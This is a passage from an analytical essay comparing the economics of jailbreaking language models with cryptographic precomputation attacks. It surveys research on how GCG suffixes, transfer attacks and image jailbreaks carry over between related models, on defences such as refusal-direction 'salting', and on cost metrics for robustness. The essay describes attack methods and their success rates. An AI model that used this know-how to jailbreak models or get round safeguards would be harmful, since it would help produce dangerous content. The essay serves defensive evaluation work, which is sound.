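In Logjam, a database of logarithms for one prime works only against servers that use that prime. Language models, however, can be partly alike. Two products may run the same weights, the billions of numbers set in training. One model may be a fine-tuned version of another. Or two companies may have trained their models separately on much the same text from the internet. This section is about how much a target, meaning a deployed model, must share with the attacker's model for an old jailbreak to work on it.

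### The same weights

If two products have the same weights and receive exactly the same text, they compute the same probabilities for each word of a response, so a jailbreak for one is also a jailbreak for the other. But chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from each of 20 open models. Another model scored every response from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For most prompts the ten scores hardly differed, but for nearly one in five they ranged from 0 to 1. An attacker may therefore have to send a good jailbreak several times, whereas a correct discrete logarithm in Logjam works on the first attempt.

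Most products also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's text. In the Sophos experiment, Vörös started with two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, and 300 GCG jailbreaks for each that all worked on the unmodified model. Changing the system prompt on LLaMA-2 left roughly 40 to 60% of its jailbreaks working.

GCG suffixes may be unusually fragile because the attacker optimizes them token by token for one exact context. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts from an attack designed for transfer. Adding a safety reminder to the target's instructions reduced their success rate on retrained versions of Llama 2 only from 69.6% to 64.8%.

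### Fine-tuned versions

Companies often fine-tune a released model for their own purposes by training it further on a smaller dataset. This usually changes the weights only slightly. In Vörös's experiment, roughly 40 to 60% of the LLaMA-2 jailbreaks still worked after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as with a new system prompt.

In a larger test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight released chat models on five datasets each, covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The table shows success rates on the fine-tuned versions. In the second and third rows, the attacker used only the released original, and a jailbreak counts as a success only if it worked on both the original and the fine-tuned version.

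| Jailbreaks | Lowest of the eight models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, made on the fine-tuned version itself | 29.6% | 49.8% | 70.2% |
| GCG, made on the original | 9.4% | 21.9% | 39.6% |
| Attack designed for transfer, made on the original | 62.6% | 75.9% | 89.0% |

If GCG works about as often on the originals as on the fine-tuned versions, then about 44% of the jailbreaks survived fine-tuning, which agrees with Vörös's figure. The last row shows that an attacker can do much better by planning for transfer from the start. Jailbreaks designed this way also survived other common changes to a model. Rounding the weights to save memory made almost no difference, and further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests, lowered the average only from 75% to 67%.

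GCG jailbreaks worked best on descendants of the model they were made on. The stronger attack's jailbreaks usually did too, but they often succeeded on more than 60% of requests even when the attacker started from an unrelated model. Success varied a good deal with the starting model, and jailbreaks made on Llama 2 13B succeeded on only about 37% of requests on other models' descendants.

An attacker can make these jailbreaks before the fine-tuned model exists, so this is precomputation in the strict sense. Partial transfer may also be enough. Suppose each GCG suffix has a 22% chance of working on a fine-tuned model. If the chances were independent, an attacker with ten different suffixes for the same request would succeed with probability 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%. (The true figure is probably lower, since a model that resists one suffix is likely to resist others.)

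The attacker may also be able to predict which jailbreaks will survive fine-tuning and keep those. Using the original Llama 2 model's internal calculations, Tan and colleagues predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would survive fine-tuning on a dataset they had not used to build the predictor.

### Rotating the refusal direction

If jailbreaks carry over to fine-tuned models because those models keep most of the original model's internals, then changing the right part of those internals should stop the transfer. Vörös's "LLM salting" tests this idea.

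Vörös's work builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues about how chat models refuse. To find the refusal direction, Vörös subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. The model refuses when a prompt moves its activations far enough along this direction.

To salt a model, Vörös fine-tuned it on a mixture of 90% ordinary instructions and 10% harmful ones. The model still had to refuse the harmful ones, but training penalized it whenever its activations pointed along the old refusal direction in any of five middle layers, so it had to learn to "refuse differently". Afterwards, only 2.75% of the old jailbreaks (about eight of the 300) worked on LLaMA-2, and 1.35% (about four) worked on Vicuna. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't change noticeably.

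The ordinary fine-tuning used the same data without the penalty, so the penalty must account for the further drop in the jailbreaks' success rate from roughly half to almost nothing. This is good evidence that the old suffixes rely on internals that the salted model no longer has. But about half of the jailbreaks also failed after ordinary fine-tuning, which left the refusal direction nearly unchanged, so they must depend on other details too. Vörös also did not compare the rotation with an equally large change in an unrelated direction, which would have shown whether the refusal direction is special.

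The results also come from a security vendor testing its own idea on two models from 2023, with one type of attack. Vörös lists larger models and other attacks as future work. The most important missing test is against an attacker who adapts to salting. Vörös suggests that salting roughly reverses the refusal direction, so that the old suffixes now push the model towards refusing. If so, an attacker who could run GCG on the salted model might find new suffixes that push it away from refusing.

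An attacker who can only send messages to the salted model can't run GCG on it, but can have another language model write jailbreaks and revise them after each refusal. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried four such attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with up to 25 attempts per request. The attacks usually worked well if the attacking model was at least as capable as the target, but success fell quickly once the target was more capable. The early Llama models, including LLaMA-2, resisted better than their general ability would suggest. These attacks don't use the refusal direction, so salting may not slow them much.

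Even eight surviving jailbreaks out of 300 would be useful to someone who can try them all.

Tan and colleagues tested a defence that is closer to a password salt in one respect, because it depends on a secret random key. Before fine-tuning, the company uses the key to rearrange and rescale the model's weights without changing any of its outputs. This cut the transfer attack's success rate from 69.6% to 18.2% on descendants of Llama 2 7B, and to between 23% and 31% on those of three other models. An attacker who guessed keys at random needed about 12 GPU-hours per guess, and the best of ten guesses reached a success rate of 29.9% on average.

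This result is surprising because rearranging the model doesn't change its outputs, so every old jailbreak works exactly as before until the company fine-tunes it. All the protection must come from fine-tuning that starts from differently scaled weights. A success rate of 18% or more is also far higher than it would be with a good salt.

### Models that resemble each other

Separately trained models share no weights, but they may still represent text similarly. Angell and colleagues asked whether this similarity predicts which jailbreaks transfer. They used 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The jailbreaks combined 33 strategies, such as role-play, rewording and ciphers, with 313 harmful requests.

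They defined the strength of a jailbreak on a model as its average score over the ten responses. It succeeded on a target if the best of the ten scores was at least 0.5. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. They did this separately in each model. The similarity of the two models is the number of neighbours their lists share, divided by the number that appear on either list. If the lists share 60 neighbours out of 100, the similarity is

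60 / (100 + 100 − 60) = 0.43.

This measure depends only on which prompts lie close together, so it works even if the two models' representations have different numbers of dimensions.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 means that strength doesn't help predict success, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

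Prediction generally improved as similarity rose. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, but no highly similar pair had a low one. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A high AUROC doesn't mean that most jailbreaks transfer. If only 1% of them worked on the target, and these were the strongest 1% on the source, the AUROC would still be 1.

Similar models also tend to come from the same company and to have had similar safety training, which could explain the pattern by itself. To test whether similarity is a cause, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model of each pair, the student, to imitate the other's responses to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse, but used none of the other model's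 responses to harmful requests.

The largest rise in similarity was between Gemma 2 27B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.28 to 0.42, which is equivalent to going from 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. Two unrelated lists would share about one by chance, so the models already had a lot in common. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student now did better on the model it had imitated, whether they came from the existing collection or were new GCG suffixes optimized on the student.

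This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but another possible explanation is that training on refusals made the students harder to jailbreak. The jailbreaks that still counted as strong would then be better ones, and might have done better on any model. A student trained on a third model's responses would have been a useful control. The new suffixes also remained unreliable despite the gains. In two of the three pairs, their average score on the target stayed below about 0.25 after the imitation training, judging by the scale of the plots.

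An attacker can therefore increase what the two models share by asking the target thousands of harmless questions. This adds to the one-time work, and much of this extra work applies to only one target. In Diffie-Hellman, by contrast, an attacker can't adapt a database for one prime to another.

### Suffixes that fail to transfer

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes made on open models also worked on several commercial ones, which led to the belief that these suffixes transfer widely. The preprint *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) disputed this belief, using "universal" to mean working on every model, not on every request. The published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), has a more cautious title but reaches much the same conclusion.

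Meade and colleagues made new suffixes using the combinations of models that Zou's team had found most effective, and tried them on 13 open models. The suffixes hardly increased the share of harmful responses from any of the six models that had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Among the models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, the suffixes worked on some, such as Koala-7B, but not on others. Two other automated attacks gave similar results. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction.

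When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the same settings, they got similar results, including transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo, though little to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-trained models, not that none exist.

Part of the failure may be that the suffixes were weak to begin with. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimized on Llama 2 13B, for up to 24 hours each, increased harmful responses on that model by an average of only four percentage points. A suffix that barely works on the model it was optimized on is unlikely to work on others, which fits Angell's finding about strength.

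Preference training can't fully explain the resistance, because a small model with 1.3 billion parameters remained easy to attack after such training. But imitating a resistant model's responses was clearly not enough to produce resistance. When Meade and colleagues trained another model to copy the responses of Llama 2 7B, it learned to refuse harmful requests almost as consistently, yet GCG broke it within a few steps.

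### Pictures as jailbreaks

Attackers can also jailbreak a chatbot that accepts images by optimizing a picture instead of a suffix. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these pictures also transfer, using more than 40 open models. Every picture worked across many different requests on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same language model or image-processing network. A picture optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight but did not transfer to models outside the group.

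Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer only between near-copies. Four of their models started from identical weights, and three of these then received extra training data. A picture made on the model without extra data scored about 87.5% for harmful and helpful responses on that model, and raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Longer training also reduced transfer. A picture made on a model after one pass through the training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% with no attack. A picture optimized on eight near-copies of a target usually worked almost as well on the target as on the copies, but it failed completely on a target whose training had an additional stage.

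*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why jailbreak text can transfer between models when direct changes to their internals do not. Suppose two networks always give the same responses, but one's refusals depend on the first of two internal numbers and the other's on the second. Any text that jailbreaks one will jailbreak the other, because their responses are the same. But directly changing the first number in both networks affects refusals only in the first network.

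Gupta and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose the second network's internal representation is a random rotation of the first's, and the attacker makes the most harmful change of a given size to the first network. The same change has an average effect of zero on the second network. If each representation has H numbers, the typical size of the effect is about 1/√H of the effect on the first network, or 1.6% for H = 4,096.

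Each model that Schaeffer's team tested has its own adapter, a component that turns a picture into internal numbers for the language model. A picture therefore acts much like a direct change to the language model's internals. Text, by contrast, enters every model in the same form. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that text suffixes optimized on two of these models transferred to others, though the success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

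They also optimized strings of internal numbers and inserted them directly into language models. These strings worked on the models they were made for but hardly ever on separately trained ones. They transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, saved at different points during fine-tuning on three datasets. The fine-tuned versions represented the same text almost identically, with cosine similarities above 0.9 (1 means pointing in the same direction), compared with below 0.05 for separately developed models.

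The explanation accounts well for the pictures, but text transfers better than pictures only if the two models respond to it similarly. Llama 2 7B and 13B take the same kind of text as input, yet suffixes didn't transfer between them.

### Newer attacks

More recent attacks transfer better, at least to some targets. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) reports that prompts optimized on a single model tend to work on others. In tests for *VERA* (2025), prompts made on Llama 2 7B succeeded 62.8% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 55.8% on Baichuan2-7B, while prompts made on GPT-3.5 succeeded 78.9% and 60.9% of the time. But Vicuna learned to refuse only by imitation, and Meade and colleagues found it easy to attack, so the high success rates on Vicuna are partly due to its weakness as a target.

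Other recent results are much less favourable to the attacker. In *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), suffixes made on a small Llama 3.2 model raised that model's rate of harmful responses from 6% to 18%, and success dropped considerably when the suffixes came from a different model.

In Logjam, every server announced its prime, but a company may not disclose which model its product runs or how it has fine-tuned that model. If it doesn't, the attacker has to test stored jailbreaks on the product, and each failed attempt may alert the company.

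## The argument from cryptography, premise by premise

If the comparison with cryptography holds, it should change how people measure the robustness of AI models. The argument has four premises:

1. Many targets share something fixed that the attacker can learn or imitate.
2. Most of the work of an attack depends only on that shared thing.
3. The attacker can apply the result to each new target at small cost.
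4. The result stays valid long enough to repay the work.

Therefore, people should judge robustness by the cost per target and not by the cost of the first break.

| Case | Do the targets share something? | Does the attacker do most of the work once? | Is each new target cheap? | Does the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanManager hashes | Yes, the hash function | Yes, about two weeks on one workstation | Yes, 13.6 seconds | Yes, for years |
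| Net-NTLMv1 | Yes, if the attacker fixes the challenge | Yes, almost 30 years on one graphics card | Yes, about an hour per key | Yes, while anyone uses the protocol |
| 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | Yes, the prime | Yes, 89,000 core-hours | Yes, 10 core-minutes | Yes, ten years for the Apache prime |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Yes, the curve | Only with about 2^171 steps of preparation | No, still 2^85 steps | Yes |
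| Universal perturbations | Roughly: the network and the kind of image | Yes, as little as seven GPU-hours | Yes, one addition | Until the network changes enough |
| Universal jailbreak prompts | Yes, the model | Yes, from minutes to hours | Yes, pasting | Until the developer blocks the prompt |
| Prompts transferred to another model | Partly | Yes, on a model the attacker has | Yes, but the prompt often fails | Until either side of the match changes |

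LanManager hashes, Net-NTLMv1 and the 512-bit primes satisfy every premise. Elliptic curves fail because no feasible preparation makes the next key easy to break. For AI models, the doubtful premises are those about what the targets share and how long the result lasts.

Preparation against AI models often takes little work, so it can be worthwhile even if the result soon stops working. Suppose an attacker handles q targets a day and the result lasts L days. If preparation takes P work and reduces the work per target from s to c, it saves work overall once qL exceeds P/(s − c). For a universal GCG suffix, this happens at about 25 requests, so a suffix that works for only a day could be worth making.

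### When the first break still matters

The conclusion is too strong even where all four premises are true. After the precomputation for a 1,024-bit prime, each logarithm takes only about 30 core-days, but the precomputation itself takes millions of core-years. The difficulty of the first break therefore still protects people from a criminal gang that doesn't have that much computing power.

The number of targets, n, also matters. For someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon, n is close to 1, and the first break takes nearly all the effort. A defender who worries mainly about such people has good reason to keep measuring that effort.

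But people may use a jailbreak that a stranger found. Once somebody publishes a working prompt, P is zero for everyone else, just as it is for people who download Mandiant's tables. So n should include everyone's uses, and the defender usually can't know how many there will be. I would therefore conclude only that an evaluation should report P and c separately, along with the success rate.

### Calculated coverage and sampled success

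Oechslin could calculate a rainbow table's coverage from a formula, but an attacker with a jailbreak has to estimate its coverage by trying it on a sample of requests, and this testing takes up much of the budget.

Timm and colleagues calculated how many test requests an attacker needs to check whether a prompt works on at least 75% of requests. Rejecting 95% of the prompts that only just reach 75%, while recognizing 80% of those that reach 85%, takes 103 test requests per prompt. Most candidates fail badly, so a sensible attacker first tries each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. This check lowers the median price of a universal jailbreak across five threat areas from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5 and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

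*AutoRISE* (2026), which describes an AI agent that develops attack strategies by itself, reports similar results. Two runs cost $115.85 in total, and between 54% and 72% of the spending went on models that judged whether the attacks had worked.

In the analogy's defense, testing is also one-time work that the attacker can spread over all later targets, and the theory behind rainbow tables was also an approximation that Hellman and Oechslin checked by experiment. However, a sample supports predictions only about similar requests. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in chemistry, at an estimated $102 each, but none in biology. A rainbow table also has limits of this kind, but its maker chooses them and knows exactly which passwords lie outside them.

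### Pasting a prompt

An attacker with a rainbow table must still do millions of hash computations for each password, and one with a database of logarithms must still do the descent. An attacker with a universal prompt has almost no work left to do. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested the same short text on harmful requests to the chatbot Kimi K3.1 Pro. The chatbot complied with 0.3% of the requests when they asked directly and with up to 99.4% when they used the text.

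This difference strengthens the argument, since it makes c smaller than in Logjam. It also changes what the attacker should count as a target, which in *AutoRISE* is a whole model. Finding the attacks cost about $116, and trying them on one more model cost $1 to $3. P/n falls to c only after 39 to 116 models, which is probably more than most attackers care about. The one-time cost therefore makes up most of the average, whereas an attacker who used the Apache prime could attack enough targets for descent to make up most of it.

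The attacks also differ in who does the computing. The password attacker runs the online phase on a private machine. With a commercial chatbot, the developer's servers produce the harmful answer, so the developer can charge for it, limit the number of attempts or close the account. Even a prompt that takes no work to paste can be hard to use if the attacker loses an account with each failed attempt.

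### What the defender can see

Every request to a hosted chatbot passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can study the prompts that worked, then train the model to refuse them or add a filter. By contrast, a person whose password hash has leaked can't see the attacker search a rainbow table.

Cryptographic defenders can also respond once they know about an attack. Adrian and colleagues report that the major browser makers began rejecting short primes in response to Logjam. Stored logarithms for a 512-bit prime are useless against an updated browser, and an attacker can't adapt them to a longer prime.

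Blocking a jailbreak is less final. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers block the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote the prompts but kept the underlying techniques, many of which still worked. A filter can remove the stored result and still leave the attacker with most of what they learned from the earlier search, which gives the next search a smaller P.

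Developers also have to use the information they have. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without changes. Results from two versions of Grok are mixed. An expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four threat areas, Timm and colleagues found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. If people run a model on their own computers, its developer doesn't see their prompts and can't force them to install a better version.

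The premise that a result lasts holds for only some models. Whether it does depends on the developer's diligence, whereas a logarithm modulo a given prime stays correct forever.

### A bound for salts and none for models

Dong and colleagues proved a limit on how much an attacker can gain from S bits of advice when there are K possible salts. The limit applies to any task in any of the standard idealized models, including those for ciphers and for groups like elliptic curves. They also proved that advice helps even a quantum attacker find collisions by no more than about S/K, apart from small factors.

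No comparable theorem exists for LLM salting. Vörös's measurements on two small models don't establish how salting would perform on a third model or against a different attack.

There is also reason to doubt that anyone will prove such a theorem soon. In the proof for hash functions, each salt gives an independent random function, so an attacker learns nothing about one by studying another. But a chatbot's owner wants every copy to answer ordinary questions equally well, so the copies have to stay alike in most respects. An attacker can then look for jailbreaks that depend on what the copies have in common.

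The best answer to this objection is that real hash functions don't come with a proof either. Nobody has shown that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, and people trust it because many capable attackers have failed to break it. A method of changing models could earn trust in the same way, but it would have to survive attackers who know about the change, and defences for language models have a poor record on this. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Milad Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks against 12 recent defences and achieved success rates above 90%. The papers that introduced those defences had reported that almost no attacks got through.

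P would limit how much even a perfect salt for models could help. If a search cost $58, as Timm and colleagues estimate for Grok 4.5, repeating it for a thousand copies would cost only $58,000.

### Jailbreaks found by skill

The work of finding a jailbreak by hand is much harder to predict than the computing for Logjam.

The protocol in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is one way developers try to estimate P, in hours. Participants get access to a protected model and eight harmful requests. They look for one strategy that works on all eight, then submit it and report how long it took to develop. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. The estimate depends on who took part and how well they tracked their time.

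One reply is that skill also affects how much computing time cryptographic attacks take. Better ideas made descent far faster than early papers had reported, and estimates of computing time assume that nobody will find a better method.

More computing can also sometimes substitute for skill. Based on counts from Timm and colleagues, a random search needs about 12 times as many candidates as an expert to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two methods also found the same models and threat areas weak, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs. In these tests, the expert seems to have searched the same space of candidates more efficiently.

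Neither method succeeded on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no such exchange rate for them. Timm and colleagues could only estimate, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using their random search would have to spend more than $14,200 per threat area if a working combination exists. But the UK institute's success with GPT-5.5 showed that a failed random search can be a very poor guide to what a skilled person can do. This leaves P without a reliable estimate, which is the most serious difference from cryptography.

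### The master key

Another security model for attacks that work on many victims is the class break, a vulnerability that breaks every system of a certain type (Schneier, 2016, *Class Breaks*). A burglar has to pick mechanical locks one at a time, but an attacker who finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a key card that opens all of them, then publish the software so that anyone can do the same.

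Schneier's idea of a class break fits jailbreaks well because the work can consist of one clever person's insight, with no large computation, and people without any skill can use the result. Schneier also expects attackers to exploit a class break repeatedly until somebody fixes the flaw, which describes jailbreaks better than it describes the precomputed logarithms in Logjam.

Schneier compares class breaks to floods, which hit a whole neighbourhood at once, rather than to burglaries, which hit one house at a time. Insurers can handle both, but attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and adjust. They do the same after a developer blocks a jailbreak.

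The master key is a worse model than precomputation for partial success, because a key card either opens a door or doesn't, while a suffix may work on a fifth of requests. Precomputation also explains when preparation is worthwhile and how more of it improves the result, which the master key does not. Extra sieving made each descent faster in Logjam, and extra training photographs made universal perturbations work more often.

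### The exploit in a monoculture

Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared this dominance to a farm with a single crop. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Buying more computers of the same kind doesn't protect against this. Geer and colleagues recommended diversity, so that one attack can't reach everything.

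An essay published by Lawfare adds that a monoculture weakens resistance to targeted faults in particular. The internet's designers had planned for random ones.

The monoculture model explains why n can be so large better than precomputation does. Customers choose the same few products for their price and convenience, and the attacker benefits. The model also fits the finding that jailbreaks transfer best between closely related models, such as a released model and its fine-tuned versions. The comparison is weaker on how attacks spread, because a worm copies itself from one computer to the next, while somebody usually has to send a jailbreak to each model.

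The recommended defence also works differently for AI models. A company benefits from using an unusual model if attackers want its chatbot to reveal private data. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask any chatbot. Timm and colleagues warn that such people could look for the model that is easiest to break, since the cost of breaking the models they tested varies more than a hundredfold. More variety may then help such an attacker, who needs only one weak model. Password cracking has no equivalent, because one person's password can't replace another's.

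The industry seems to be borrowing from software security rather than cryptography. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and their ease of deployment. The proposal resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. Scope and ease of deployment correspond roughly to n and c.

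The software exploit is probably the best of these models for jailbreaks that experts write by hand, since it covers both the role of skill and the possibility of a fix. Precomputation is a better model for universal perturbations and GCG suffixes, because a computer does the work and the attacker can get a better result by using more computation.

### Scoring models by attacker compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models as cryptographers judge ciphers, by the work needed to break them. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL FLOPs, so 250 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model take

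2 × 8 × 10^9 × 250 = 4 × 10^12 FLOPs,

or 4 TFLOPs. Computing gradients takes about twice as much again.

The attack gets up to ten attempts at each harmful request. Another model judges the response to each attempt, and the attempts end at the first success. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the work of the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker, then average it over all requests. Their main score is this average at the point where the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

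The comparison covers three attacks on ten open models. The first picks at random from eight ready-made templates. The second, PAIR, has a language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third is GCG. The table gives scores in TFLOPs for seven of the models on 200 requests. "Never" means that the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests in ten attempts.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
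|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, before chat training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after learning from examples | Never | Never | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | Never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

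GCG needed 20 times as much work to break the larger Qwen 2.5 model as the smallest one, but the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Extra safety training made Qwen 3 somewhat harder to break with PAIR and the templates, but easier with GCG. Tulu 3 was most robust in the middle of its training. A second set of 100 requests gave nearly the same rankings, though some requests appear in both sets.

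These scores distinguish between models with similar success rates. After ten attempts, the templates had succeeded on 99% of requests with the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 94% with the largest, so the two look almost equally weak by that measure.

Ehghaghi and colleagues don't count one-time work and work per request separately. GCG and PAIR start a new search for every request, so their scores estimate s, the work per target without preparation. The scores for the templates leave out the effort of inventing them. Comparing the columns therefore compares the work of finding an attack with the work of using one that was already found.

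Part of the score is also work that an attacker could skip. A response from the smallest Qwen 2.5 model takes about 0.3 TFLOPs, so nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs for the templates must come from the judge. Someone who already knows that a template works can do without one. (The judge's stated input length would imply about 30 TFLOPs per check, more than the reported total, so the absolute figures are uncertain.)

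Ehghaghi and colleagues tested reuse in one experiment, trying GCG suffixes from a small model on Qwen 3 8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of the requests in the larger set and 6% in the smaller. The paper names two different source models in different places. Extra computation on the source model soon stopped helping, so the success rate was not high even though each attempt took little computation.

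### Other measures of cost

Several other recent measures also restart the count with each request. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives every attack the same number of calls to the target model per request, so a universal prompt that works immediately counts as one call, however long it took to find. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit for successes that took more steps, but even the slowest success earns at least 0.8 out of 1.

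*TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort per request divided by the success rate. If b is the average effort and r the success rate, N requests give

Nb / Nr = b / r,

and the number of requests cancels. With a one-time cost P, the result is (P/N + b) / r instead, and N no longer cancels. A measure without N can't show whether an attack gets cheaper with use.

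Timm and colleagues, by contrast, estimate only P, the price of finding one reusable jailbreak. Of these papers, only *AutoRISE* gives both amounts.

### Equal first breaks, unequal models

A made-up example shows why both amounts matter. Suppose attackers have measured the work for three models in hours of computing:

| Model | One-time work (P) | Work per request (c) | First break | Average over 1,000 requests |
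|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.005 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.2 |

Models A and B look equally robust if you measure only the first break, but over a thousand requests B takes about 45 times as much work to break as A. The first break of model C takes ten times as much work as that of B, but from the twentieth request onwards the average work per request is lower for C than for B.

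The success rate can reverse the order again. If the prompt for model A works on only 2% of a thousand requests while the attack on B always works, each success takes about 5.5 hours of work for A and 5 for B.

Real attacks that require the same one-time work can also differ in success rate. With the term that Ben-Tov and colleagues added to the GCG objective, an attacker on Llama 3.1 could expect about 95 successes in a thousand new requests instead of 21, from the same work.
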